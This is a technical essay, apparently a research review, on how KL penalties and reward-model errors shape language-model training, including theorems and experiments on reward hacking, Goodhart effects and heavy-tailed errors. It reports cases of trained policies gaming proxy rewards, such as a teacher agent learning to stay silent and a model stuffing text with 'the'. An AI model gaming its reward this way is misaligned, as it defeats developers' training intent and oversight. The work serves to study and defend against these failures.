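| Neither good nor overrated | 0.81 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Good | 0.09 | 7.4 | 0.25 |
| Overrated | 0.09 | 7.4 | 0.25 |
| Good and overrated | 0.01 | 54.6 | 0.20 |

The share of good answers rises from 10% to 45%, the same as training on V would achieve. Overrated answers also become more common, but they don't displace good ones. They do increase the divergence from the base policy, which is 0.82 nats, whereas training on V would have needed only 0.41.

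Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give a formula that also covers dependent errors. When a policy is trained on the proxy U, the gain in any reward equals that reward's covariance, under the base policy, with the weight exp(U/β)/Z. They use this to derive the exact loss of true utility from training on U instead of V. They conclude that the impact of the error grows exponentially as β falls, and that this explains why aggressive training leads to reward hacking. But by their formula, if the error is independent of V, the loss at the penalized optimum is zero at every β, however large the error.

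If the error is independent of true utility V, overoptimization also cannot occur. Loosening the penalty by increasing 1/β never lowers expected V, because expected V changes at a rate equal to the variance of V under the current policy, which is never negative.

### Theorem 4 and what it needs

Theorem 4 of Kwa and colleagues concerns the limit as β goes to zero. If V has no upper bound, the factorization gives their conclusion in one more step. For any level M,

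$$\Pr_{\pi_\beta}(V \le M) \;\le\; \frac{e^{-1/\beta}}{\Pr_{\pi_0}(V > M+1)},$$

because each answer with V above M + 1 gains at least e^(1/β) times as much weight from its utility as an answer with V at or below M. The right-hand side goes to zero, so V almost always exceeds M, whatever M is. Very low values of V can't offset this, because their weights vanish even faster. Expected utility therefore grows without limit. If V does have an upper bound, expected utility approaches that bound.

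This argument requires V and X to be independent, V to be unbounded, and the averages of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β) to be finite for every positive β. The published theorem differs on the first and third requirements.

As printed, Theorem 4 requires X and V to be light-tailed, V to be unbounded, and U to have a continuous distribution. It omits the condition that X and V are independent, which the paper mentions in several other places, including the heading above the theorem. The theorem is false without that condition. If V is standard normal and X = −2V, all the printed conditions hold, but U = −V, so training drives true utility V down without limit.

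The short proof in the paper's appendix also has a gap. It splits the optimal policy's answers at the median of U. When errors are independent, the average V in the half with higher U is at least the overall average. So expected V is at least half of expected V plus half of the average V in the lower half. The proof then assumes that the first of these terms goes to infinity, which is what it was supposed to show. The factorization closes the gap and doesn't need U to be continuous.

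A more substantive problem is that light-tailed errors don't guarantee that an optimal policy exists. An exponential distribution counts as light-tailed, but if the error X is exponential with mean 1, the average of exp(X/β) is infinite when β is 1 or less. The penalized reward then has no upper limit, so no policy is optimal. For example, a policy that changes only the error, raising its mean from 1 to m, gains m − 1 in proxy reward and has a KL divergence of m − 1 − ln m nats from the reference policy. When β is 0.5, its penalized reward grows without limit as m increases, while true utility stays the same. When β is above 1, an optimal policy exists and gives the error a mean of β/(β − 1), which is 11 at β = 1.1.

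If the true utility V is normal with variance 1, the optimal policy raises its mean by 1/β. With this error, that gain is always less than 1, and Theorem 4's limit doesn't exist. Normal errors and bounded errors satisfy the stronger condition, because their exponential averages are finite at every rate.

"Arbitrarily high" is also an idealization for a language model, because it has finitely many possible answers. Suppose a prompt has a million equally likely answers, each with V and X drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. As β goes to zero, the policy concentrates on the single answer with the highest U, whose V is about 3.4 on average. The highest V among the million answers is about 4.9 on average. The cancellation is a good approximation while the policy spreads its probability over many answers, but it fails when only a few are left.

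### The same β or the same KL divergence?

The cancellation applies to two policies trained with the same β. Kwa and colleagues note that developers often adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target. In that case, the error does lower the true reward the policy achieves.

The normal case shows how large it is. Let V and X be independent and normal under the base policy, with variances 1 and σ². Reweighting by exp(U/β) shifts a normal distribution without changing its width, so V rises by 1/β and X rises by σ²/β. The divergence is (1 + σ²)/(2β²), and eliminating β gives

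$$\text{rise in } V = \sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{KL}}{1+\sigma^2}}.$$

With 8 nats of KL divergence and an error with the same variance as true utility, true utility rises by 2.83, compared with 4 if there were no error.

| Standard deviation of error | β that gives 8 nats | Rise in U | Rise in V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 5.7 | 2.83 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 12.6 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 40.2 | 0.40 |

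Part of the KL budget goes to increasing the error instead of utility. When the error is ten times as variable as utility, the proxy reward rises by 40 and true utility by 0.4. The optimizer mostly selects answers that the reward model overrates, but it still makes the answers slightly better.

A developer can reduce this waste by averaging several reward models. If nine models have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 1/3, and the rise in V at 8 nats goes from 2.83 to 3.79. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove more generally that, for bounded rewards, the gap between the results of training on an average of n models and training on V shrinks like 1/√n. They assume that the errors average out to zero across training runs, so the theorem doesn't cover mistakes that all the models share, such as a preference for long answers.

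### A guarantee without independence

A weaker guarantee holds however the error is related to utility. An error with mean μ under the base policy is sub-Gaussian with scale σ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{t(X-\mu)}\right] \le e^{t^2\sigma^2/2} \quad\text{for every } t.$$

This means the error's tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any error confined to an interval of width w meets this condition, with σ = w/2.

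The bound follows from the identity for the optimal policy. No policy's penalized reward can exceed β ln Z. Applying this to the reward t(X − μ), with a penalty of weight 1, gives

$$t\,(\mathbb{E}_\pi[X]-\mu) \;\le\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}.$$

Dividing by t and choosing the t that makes the right-hand side smallest, which is √(2KL)/σ, yields

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[X]-\mu \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}.$$

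At 8 nats, the mean error can rise by at most 4σ. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves this bound for rewards using a standard lemma on concentration inequalities, and the bound applies equally to errors. When the reward is normal, the optimal policy achieves the bound exactly, although Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe it as one that no policy achieves. In the case with unit error, U has a standard deviation of √2, so it rises by 4√2, or about 5.7.

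Since the change in V is the change in U minus the change in X, the bound also limits how far true utility can fall. A policy that is 8 nats from the base policy, with proxy reward at least as high, can't have lost more than 4σ of true utility. If its proxy reward has risen by more than 4σ, its true utility must also have risen. In the normal case with σ = 1, the rise of 5.7 in U guarantees that V rises by at least 1.7, and the actual rise is 2.83.

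However, the bound doesn't guarantee any gain in utility. Suppose the error X is standard normal and the utility V is −0.99X, so that the proxy U = X + V is 0.01X. Training on U to a KL divergence of 8 nats raises the mean of X by 4 and that of U by 0.04, but lowers that of V by 3.96. V falls by nearly as much as the bound allows, even though the error is light-tailed. Light tails make the loss finite and predictable, but whether there is a loss depends on how the error relates to utility.

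Unlike the factorization, the bound covers every policy and not just the optimal one, which is an advantage in practice. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, with the theoretical optimum. They used a one-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts and a seven-billion-parameter model to give safe answers. At each level of divergence they tested, both algorithms gained far less reward than the optimal policy would have, while sampling many answers and keeping the best one came close to the optimum. So trained policies may not resemble π_β closely, but the bound still limits their errors based on their divergence.

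A designer who fixes β can turn the bound on proxy reward into a limit on the divergence. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) subtracts the penalty from the bound and finds that the difference, σ√(2KL) − β·KL, is largest at KL = σ²/(2β²), where σ is now the scale of U. The difference is negative when KL exceeds 2σ²/β² nats, so any policy further than that from the base policy scores worse than the base policy on the penalized reward, and training on that reward does not favor it.

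For errors with tails like an exponential's, Mroueh gives a version of the bound with an extra term, c·KL, where c measures how slowly the tail falls. With an exponential error of mean 1, the bound at 8 nats is 4 + 8 = 12, and the largest rise any policy can achieve is 10.4. Doubling the divergence to 16 nats increases the largest rise to 19, whereas for a normal error it increases only from 4 to 5.7.

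Theorem 2 of Kwa and colleagues is the general form of these results. If V is light-tailed and the divergence from the base policy is bounded, then expected V is bounded too, and it approaches the base policy's value as the divergence goes to zero. The same holds for a light-tailed error. Unlike Theorem 4, this result holds in the exponential example, because the derivation above needs the average of exp(tX) to be finite for at least one positive t, not for all of them. Kwa and colleagues apply it to true utility to show that a policy very close to the base policy can't be much better than it. This is a problem when the error is heavy-tailed, because the proxy reward then has no such limit.

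Mroueh also shows that the gain in true utility is at most the gain in proxy reward minus a term for how much the proxy overrates answers. Mroueh takes this upper limit to explain why true reward eventually dips in experiments, but an upper limit can't show that anything falls. In the normal case, true utility keeps rising as the penalty loosens, even though the proxy overrates the policy's answers more and more.

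### How good is the base policy?

All these guarantees are relative to the base policy, so if the base policy is poor, a policy near it may also be poor. A limit on divergence also constrains rare behavior only weakly. To make an event certain when it has probability q under the base policy, a policy needs a divergence of ln(1/q) nats. With 8 nats, it can therefore do in every answer something that the base policy does once in 3,000 answers, or do in 63% of answers something that the base policy does once in a million. The limit completely rules out only events that the base policy never produces.

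This matters because the base policy is usually a model trained to predict what people write. Developers may trust those people but not every odd continuation that the model gives a small probability. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a KL limit to a learned imitator can't be relied on to control a capable agent, even if the people the imitator learned from would never misbehave.

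Part of the problem is the direction of the divergence. Training on human demonstrations makes KL(human‖imitator) small, so the imitator seldom rules out things that people do, but it can still give some probability to things that people never do. If people never take an action and the imitator takes it one time in a thousand, KL(human‖imitator) is only 0.001 nats. A new policy identical to the imitator then has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the human policy.

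*Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) studies imitators judged in the other direction, by KL(learner‖teacher). This divergence is infinite if the learner ever does something the teacher never does. But the learner needs the teacher's action probabilities, which another model can supply but a human demonstrator can't. Rare actions would also remain a problem. If the teacher takes an action once in a billion times and the learner takes it once in a thousand, KL(learner‖teacher) is only about 0.013 nats. A policy that always takes the action then has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the learner and 20.7 nats from the teacher.

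Cohen and colleagues' main theorem shows that the gap can be large in new situations. The theorem is about an ideal Bayesian imitator that starts with every computable hypothesis about how people act and gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. The proof pairs each hypothesis with a second one that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before. From then on, the second hypothesis predicts that the person will follow a policy with nearly the highest possible proxy reward.

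The twin's program is Δ bits longer, which is enough to describe the event, the reward and a search for a high-scoring policy. Until the event happens, the data fit both hypotheses equally well, so the twins keep at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. When the event happens, the agent can switch to the high-scoring policy with a total KL divergence of at most about 0.69Δ nats over the rest of its life. If Δ were 1,000 bits, that total would be at most about 693 nats.

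More training data barely helps. It affects the bound only by raising the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving car developers, who keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Under the theorem, a near-optimal policy for the proxy exists within a modest KL budget. This is dangerous only if such policies are harmful and the agent can find one. Cohen and colleagues assume both, citing Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell among others for the first. They accept that the main limitation of their negative results is that the ideal imitator cannot be built, but argue that a failure of perfectly careful reasoning should worry anyone building increasingly careful systems.

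They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model, as both the base policy and the simulated environment. The agent played a teacher talking to a student and was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies, as scored by another model. A fixed penalty per token worked poorly because the agent either ignored it after finding a good strategy or never learned anything, so they gave the agent a hard budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

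With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, which counted as neutral and earned half of the maximum reward each time. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, silence was the predictable continuation, so each further silence added almost no KL divergence. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it followed this strategy only some of the time. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the base model's teacher to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

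Each reply scored between 0 and 1 and the conversations were short, so the total reward was bounded and heavy tails can't explain this failure. The highest-scoring behavior was bad teaching, so error and utility were dependent. Cohen and colleagues add that a silent teacher is probably rarer than one in 22,000 (about e¹⁰) in the conversations that Mixtral learned from, so the agent's divergence from real teachers was probably more than 10 nats. This is a guess, because they didn't measure the training data. They also say that the experiment confirms only part of their argument, because silence is a simple strategy for reasons unrelated to its high reward.

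The light-tailed guarantees require their assumptions to hold under the imitator's distribution. A reward model's errors could look small and light-tailed on text written by people but be large on strange text that the imitator produces once in ten thousand answers. A few nats of KL divergence from the imitator are enough to make such text common.

Cohen and colleagues propose a different base policy, a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and assigns each action the lowest probability that any model assigns it. Suppose three models assign one action probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and assign the only alternative 0.8, 0.9 and 1. The pessimistic imitator then takes the first action with probability 0, takes the second with probability 0.8, and asks a person for help with probability 0.2.

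If the true demonstrator is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. A policy therefore diverges at least as much from the imitator as from the demonstrator, so a limit on its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the demonstrator. If the demonstrator was among the original hypotheses, the set can be chosen so that it contains the demonstrator throughout with probability as close to 1 as desired. The probability of asking for help also falls toward zero over time, since the cubes of these probabilities have a finite sum.

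This corrects the reference point but not the errors in the reward. It is also impossible to compute exactly, and Cohen and colleagues had no tractable approximation to test. They suggest that an ensemble of models might be a step towards one. But if a mistake could be catastrophic, they would first want good reason to believe that the ensemble includes every important hypothesis.

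## Why can a KL penalty fail when reward errors are heavy-tailed?

With a light-tailed reward, a policy that stays within a few nats of the base policy can raise average reward only by a limited amount. A heavy tail removes that limit, because the policy can answer normally almost all the time and very occasionally give an answer whose reward is large enough to dominate the average. Doing this barely increases the KL divergence. The weakness matters because developers still rely on the KL penalty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook updated since, says that most implementations use one as of 2026.

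### High reward for almost no divergence

Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues is stated for distributions of reward rather than for policies. If a distribution is heavy-tailed and has a finite mean, then for any target M and any ε above 0, some other distribution has a mean above M and a KL divergence from the original below ε.

The proof builds that distribution by shifting the rewards so that the base mean is 0, then choosing a number c larger than M and a threshold t well above c. The new distribution raises the total probability of rewards above t from its base value, p, to c/t. It keeps the relative probabilities of those rewards the same and scales down all other probabilities so that the total is still 1.

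Rewards above t average more than t, and the remaining rewards average less than 0. Moving probability c/t − p from the lower group to the upper one therefore raises the mean by more than

$$\left(\frac{c}{t}-p\right)t = c - tp.$$

Because the base mean is finite, tp goes to zero as t grows, so the new mean eventually exceeds M.

The divergence is easy to calculate because the ratio of new to old probability takes only two values, one on each side of the threshold:

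$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \left(1-\frac{c}{t}\right)\ln\frac{1-c/t}{1-p} + \frac{c}{t}\ln\frac{c/t}{p}.$$

The part of the divergence from rewards below t vanishes as t grows. The part from rewards above t is less than (c/t) ln(1/p). By the definition of a heavy tail, p exceeds e^(−a·t) for every positive a once t is large enough. Then ln(1/p) is less than a·t, so the part above t is less than a·c. Since a can be as small as we like, the divergence goes to zero. With an exponential tail, ln(1/p) would equal t, and the divergence would stay near c nats however high the threshold.

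Suppose the reward has a Pareto distribution that exceeds t with probability 1/t³. Its mean is 1.5, and rewards above t average 1.5t. With c = 10, the construction gives the following.

| Threshold t | Base probability of exceeding t | New probability | Rise in mean | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 14.9 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 15.0 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00001 | 15.0 | 0.0003 |

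Raising the mean of a standard normal reward by 15 requires a KL divergence of at least 112.5 nats. For an exponential reward with mean 1, the minimum is 12.2 nats. For the Pareto reward, the mean can grow without limit while the divergence shrinks as the threshold t rises, if the new probability of exceeding t falls a little more slowly than 1/t. When that probability is 1/t^0.8 and t is 10¹⁰, the mean rises by 150 with a divergence of about 5 × 10⁻⁷ nats.

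When the heavy tail is thinner, the construction has to use rarer outcomes. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies Weibull tails, which fall like exp(−x^θ) and are heavy when θ is below 1. With θ = 1/2 and the same c, a divergence of 0.15 nats raises the mean reward by about 10. But the threshold is about 3,500, and the base policy exceeds it with probability 2 × 10⁻²⁶, compared with 10⁻⁹ for the Pareto reward.

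Zhang and colleagues also show the failure in a simple selection rule. Given n independent Weibull rewards, the rule picks the highest with probability c/ln n and otherwise picks one at random. As n grows, the expected reward of the pick grows without limit, while the mutual information between the rewards and the choice, which is a KL divergence, stays bounded.

### From rewards to language models

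A language model generates tokens and does not directly control the distribution of its rewards. Theorem 3 of Kwa and colleagues links token choices to that distribution using two features of text generation. Adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text, and the expected reward depends only on the finished text.

The proof first multiplies the probability of each text by a factor that depends only on its reward. Texts with the same reward keep their relative proportions, so the divergence between the old and new distributions of texts equals the divergence between the corresponding distributions of reward. By Theorem 1, this divergence can be made as small as desired. The proof then turns the new distribution of texts into a policy by giving each next token its probability under that distribution, given the preceding tokens.

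For example, suppose the base policy gives each token of a particular 30-token text a probability of 1/2, so the whole text has a probability of about one in a billion. The new policy writes this text 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base policy. Its probability for the first token is 50.5%, barely above the base policy's 50%, but once 15 tokens have matched, its probability for the next one is 99.8%. The average divergence stays small because the new policy differs from the base policy mostly after sequences of tokens that it rarely writes.

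The theorem wouldn't hold in an environment with randomness that the policy can't control. If the huge rewards came from winning a lottery, a policy could buy more tickets but couldn't make each ticket more likely to win. Similarly, if a reward model added random noise to each score, no policy could raise the expected noise, however heavy its tail.

Theorem 2 shows that a light-tailed utility V cannot rise much near the base policy. Corollary 1 combines this with Theorem 3 to derive catastrophic Goodhart. Neither theorem requires the error to be independent of V.

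The corollary implies less damage than the name suggests. In the Pareto example with a threshold of 1,000,000, the new policy differs from the base policy in about one answer in 100,000. If V lies between 0 and 1, expected V can change by at most 0.00001. Training has produced no meaningful gain in V, and a developer would probably not notice the strange answers, since someone who read 1,000 answers would have a 99% chance of seeing none of them.

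V can fall substantially if it has no lower limit. Suppose the error X has the Pareto distribution above and V = −X/2, so that U = X/2. V is never positive, so its upper tail is as light as possible. The same KL divergence of 0.0003 nats then raises U by 7.5 and lowers V by the same amount.

### No penalty weight is large enough

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty works only if Z, the base policy's average of exp(U/β), is finite. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) states this condition in its version of the result. A heavy-tailed reward makes Z infinite for every β. The penalized reward then has no maximum, because its upper limit, β ln Z, is infinite. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) also derives this limit. Raising β can make Z finite when the error is exponential, but not when it is heavy-tailed. Even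 with β = 10,000, the policy in the last row of the Pareto table gains 15 in reward and incurs a penalty of only about 3.

But optimization doesn't particularly favor that policy. A policy that always gives answers with rewards above 1,000,000 has a divergence of about 41 nats and an average reward of 1.5 million. With β = 1, it scores far higher than the low-divergence policy. This is why Kwa and colleagues expect reward and divergence, and possibly true utility, to grow together when β is fixed.

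They are more pessimistic about runs in which the developer caps the divergence or adjusts β to keep it near a target. They imagine a policy with three adjustable quantities: the true quality of its answers, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme those exploits are. Once the reward is large, they argue, the policy gains more reward by sacrificing quality for more extreme exploits.

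Suppose V is standard normal, the error is Pareto with tail 1/x³, and the KL cap is 8 nats. Using all 8 nats to improve quality raises average V by 4, and using 7 raises it by 3.74. If the policy exploits the error in 1% of its answers, the remaining nat lets it multiply the size of those errors by about 3 × 10¹⁴. A policy that maximizes U would give up 0.26 of quality for that, and would do the same with the next nat. However, this only happens if such errors exist and the optimizer can find them.

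### Keeping only the answers above a threshold

Kwa and colleagues also analyze a different kind of optimization, which keeps only the base policy's answers with a proxy reward U above t. The resulting policy's divergence from the base policy is ln(1/Pr(U > t)), which grows as t rises. Their analysis therefore tests whether a heavy tail is harmful when reward and divergence grow together.

Their Theorem 5 shows that if V and X are independent, the expected V of the remaining answers returns to its base value as t grows. The theorem also requires V to have a finite mean and X to be subexponential, which is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed. X is subexponential if, when two independent copies of it have a very large sum, this is almost always because just one of them is very large. The tail of V must also be thinner than the tail of X by a factor of more than t.

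For the proof, write f for the density of V. The expected V of the remaining answers is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U>t] = \frac{\int v\,f(v)\Pr(X>t-v)\,dv}{\int f(v)\Pr(X>t-v)\,dv}.$$

The proof splits the range of V into four regions, using a margin h that grows slowly with t. Kwa and colleagues illustrate the split with t = 25 and h = 4.

- If V is below −4, X has to exceed 29. Such low values of V are rare to begin with, and the condition makes them rarer.
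- Between −4 and 4, X has to exceed something between 21 and 29. As t grows, the tail of X becomes so flat over this range that the condition hardly favors one value of V over another. V keeps its base distribution here.
- Between 4 and 21, V and X both have to be fairly large. With a subexponential X, this is much less likely than a single very large X.
- Above 21, V is large enough to pass the threshold almost unaided, but its tail is too thin for this to happen often.

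Only the region around zero matters in the limit, and V has its base distribution there.

Theorem 6 covers errors with very light tails, for which the chance of exceeding t + 1 becomes negligible compared with the chance of exceeding t as t grows. If V and X are independent and V is unbounded with a finite mean, expected V then grows without limit. An answer with V above c + 1 needs an error at least 1 smaller than an answer with V below c, and with such a tail the smaller error becomes overwhelmingly more likely. The following values are for a standard normal V and two kinds of independent error.

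| Threshold on U | Expected V, Pareto error (tail 1/x³) | Expected V, standard normal error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 2.68 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 5.10 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 50.0 |

With the Pareto error, moderate selection improves true utility, but strict selection loses that improvement. At a threshold of 100, the policy is about 14 nats from the base policy, and its answers are hardly better than the base policy's. So for independent errors, allowing more divergence isn't enough by itself to improve true utility.

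An exponential error lies between the two cases. The chance that it exceeds t + 1 is always the same fraction of the chance that it exceeds t, so Theorem 6 doesn't apply. With an exponential error of mean 1 and a standard normal V, expected V levels off at 1.

### Useless or harmful?

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the same kind of selection but look at the correlation between the measure and the goal among the top-scoring options. They call Goodhart's law weak if this correlation goes to zero, because further selection is then useless, and strong if it becomes negative, because further selection is then harmful.

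Their simplest case has a goal V spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an exponential error. If the error has a mean of 0.1, selecting the top 10% by U raises expected V from 0.5 to 0.9, but selecting the top one in a million raises it no further. Within the top 10%, or any smaller top fraction, the correlation between U and V is exactly zero, which is the weak law.

With a power-law error, the correlation turns negative. Suppose the tail is again 1/x³ and the threshold is 10. An option with V = 0 needs an error of at least 10 to pass, and errors above 10 average 15. An option with V = 1 needs an error of at least 9, and errors above 9 average 13.5, so its average score is 14.5. Among the options that pass, the worse ones therefore score higher on average. As selection tightens, expected V falls from its peak back toward its value without selection, so the only harm is the loss of earlier gains,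 as in Theorem 5.

The correlation between the measure and the goal can vanish without harming the goal. When V and the error are both normal, the correlation also goes to zero, though extremely slowly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that if the error has a tenth of the goal's standard deviation, the measure stays informative until selection is stricter than about one in 5 × 10²¹. But expected V keeps rising without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, therefore call this case benign and redefine the other terms by what happens to the goal. They call the law weak if the goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and strong if the goal falls to its minimum. The power-law case that the 2024 paper calls strong is weak under the 2025 definitions.

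El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between the measure and the goal. Under this rule, a correlation of 0.9 would allow selecting no smaller a fraction than the top 48%, and selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is much too strict in general. It comes from cases with a bounded goal, and it doesn't hold for normal errors. In one of their own examples, where goal and error both follow power laws, the rule's limit is about 1 in 256, but the harm starts only at about 1 in 4 million.

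That example also shows that the tail of the error matters only relative to the tail of the goal. If the goal has the heavier tail, El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the correlation goes to 1, and the measure improves with harder selection. If V and X are independent with the same tail of 1/x³, then when U exceeds a large threshold t, either is equally likely to be the cause, and expected V is about 0.75t. Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues requires a gap of more than one power of t for a related reason. If V has a tail of 1/v⁴ and X has 1/x³, a gap of exactly one power, expected V approaches 8/3, twice its base value of 4/3, because very large values of V are rare but just common enough to raise the average.

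### How far out does the tail begin to matter?

An error can count as heavy-tailed under a definition based on limits even when its tail has no practical effect. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found such a case but could not analyze it. They used a goal between 0 and 1 and a log-normal error whose logarithm is within about 0.16 of zero half the time. In their computations, expected V rose, fell, and then rose again to a new high, though they warn that these computations may be unreliable.

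Log-normal errors are subexponential, so by Theorem 5 expected V returns to 0.5 as the threshold rises, but only under extreme selection. By a direct calculation, expected V is about 0.85 at a threshold of 3 and still 0.57 at a threshold of 100. The error exceeds 100 with a probability of about 10⁻⁸². No training run will sample an answer with an error that large, so in practice this error behaves like a light-tailed one.

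Other errors can easily reach extreme values. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommender system whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever the system has shown. The measure of satisfaction underestimates this effect. Across 100,000 settings of the system, measured and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8, but the setting with the highest measured satisfaction, 61,099, had a true satisfaction of only 986. The best setting would have achieved 56,539. They suggest that feedback between an algorithm and its environment may often produce heavy-tailed errors. Their simulation is weak evidence for this, as they partly acknowledge. Its formula for satisfaction gives up to 100,000 points for a single perfect recommendation and almost none for a near miss, which made large discrepancies nearly inevitable.

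### Does training find the bad policies?

The theorems on KL divergence show that bad policies exist near the base policy, but a training algorithm still has to find them. In the Pareto example with a threshold of 1,000,000, the base policy produces the necessary answers once in 10¹⁸ attempts, so an algorithm that learns only from its own samples would in practice never see one.

Sampling many answers and keeping the best avoids part of this difficulty, since it needs no learning. Kwa and colleagues simulated it with up to 65,536 samples from synthetic distributions. The standard deviation of true utility, V, was twice that of most of the errors. With normal errors, true utility rose steadily with the number of samples. In five of six combinations with log-normal or Student t errors, it rose and then began to fall after about 100 to 1,000 samples. A thousand samples correspond to a KL divergence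 of only 5.9 nats. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite mean, true utility never rose noticeably.

They also trained the language model Pythia 1B with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. A reward model's score served as true utility, and the proxy reward was that score plus a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. The training software adjusted the KL penalty to keep the divergence near a target. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" rather more often than normal. Later it filled its text with the word, and the proxy reward passed a billion.

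This experiment shows how training can reach an answer that the base policy would practically never write. Each additional "the" raised the reward, so the model could get there in small steps, each of which it had some chance of sampling. If the reward were zero for everything except one bizarre text, there would be no such steps to follow. So whether training finds the tail depends on whether the errors grow gradually along some direction, and we can't tell that from the tail of the distribution. Kwa and colleagues add that the result depended on their settings and that clipping the reward would have prevented it.

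Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on rewards from a small reward model and judged the results with a stronger one. They made the rewards heavy-tailed by raising their absolute values to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping the signs, which preserves the order of all answers. With a KL penalty of fixed weight, the stronger reward model's scores rose and then collapsed as the trained policy moved away from the base policy, while the transformed reward generally kept rising.

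The collapse is evidence that a KL penalty can fail in training, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the tail. The eighth power turns rewards of 1 and 2 into 1 and 256, so the same β becomes far weaker relative to the differences between good answers. Making β much smaller without changing the reward might also have caused a collapse. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they instead added Weibull noise to the reward. If that noise was drawn afresh for each score, no policy could have raised its average, so the damage must have come from erratic updates, which is a different mechanism from the one in Theorem 3.

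In another experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the extreme rewards came from weaknesses in the reward model itself. They fed the policy's tokens directly to an eight-billion-parameter reward model, without the prompt, to provoke nonsensical outputs with high scores. Under a KL penalty, the target reward kept rising while a separate reward model's score first rose and then fell. Zhang and colleagues describe the resulting rewards as heavy-tailed because their exponential averages grew faster than a normal distribution's, but an exponential distribution would also pass that test. They also measured these rewards under a policy trained to attack the reward model, whereas the theorems concern rewards under the base policy.

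### The same failure with a bounded reward

A real language model has only finitely many outputs, so its reward isn't strictly heavy-tailed, Z is finite, and a best policy exists. (Kwa and colleagues also found that the reward models they sampled looked light-tailed.) But the failure can still occur without an infinite tail.

Suppose one useless output has base probability q and proxy reward B, and all other outputs have proxy reward 0. Under the best policy for a penalty of weight β, the useless output has probability

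$$\frac{q\,e^{B/\beta}}{1-q+q\,e^{B/\beta}},$$

which reaches one half when B/β is about ln(1/q). With β = 0.1 and B = 5, that happens at q = e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 in 10²². The change is abrupt. For the same q, a reward of 4.5 would give the output 0.7% of the policy's answers, and a reward of 5.5 would give it 99.3%.

Individual texts routinely have probabilities as low as 2 in 10²². For example, a 100-token text has about this probability if the base policy gives each token a 61% chance.

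The square-root bound for light-tailed rewards still holds here, but it is too loose to be informative. At the halfway point, the best policy is 24.3 nats from the base policy. If we assume only that the reward lies between 0 and 5, the bound allows a rise of up to 17, although the reward can't rise by more than 5.

As in this example, an output or group of outputs with reward B and base probability q can take over when B exceeds β ln(1/q). In a heavy tail, B eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of ln(1/q), so for every β, some output or group of outputs can take over. In a finite model, a large enough β prevents takeover, but the β in use may be too small for the worst available output.

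Takeover is harder when good answers also score highly. Suppose that 1% of the base policy's answers are good and have a proxy reward of 4. With β = 0.1, the useless output with reward 5 now overtakes the good answers only if q is above 0.01 × e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 2 million. If the reward model gives good answers nearly the top score, a much weaker KL penalty can therefore prevent takeover. But as β goes to zero, the highest-scoring output always takes over.

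### Clipping the reward

The simplest defense is to clip the reward, replacing every value above some ceiling with the ceiling. A policy can then gain little from very rare answers. With a ceiling of 10 in the Pareto example, the policy with a threshold of 1,000,000 gains less than 0.0001 in average reward instead of 15.

The designer has to limit the reward of each answer, not just the average reward. Kwa and colleagues consider an objective that applies a bounded function, such as a sigmoid, to the average reward and then subtracts the KL penalty. A policy can use rare answers with extremely high rewards to push the average far into the flat part of the sigmoid while barely increasing the KL divergence. Since there is little reward left to gain, the optimal policy stays close to the base policy, and true utility hardly improves.

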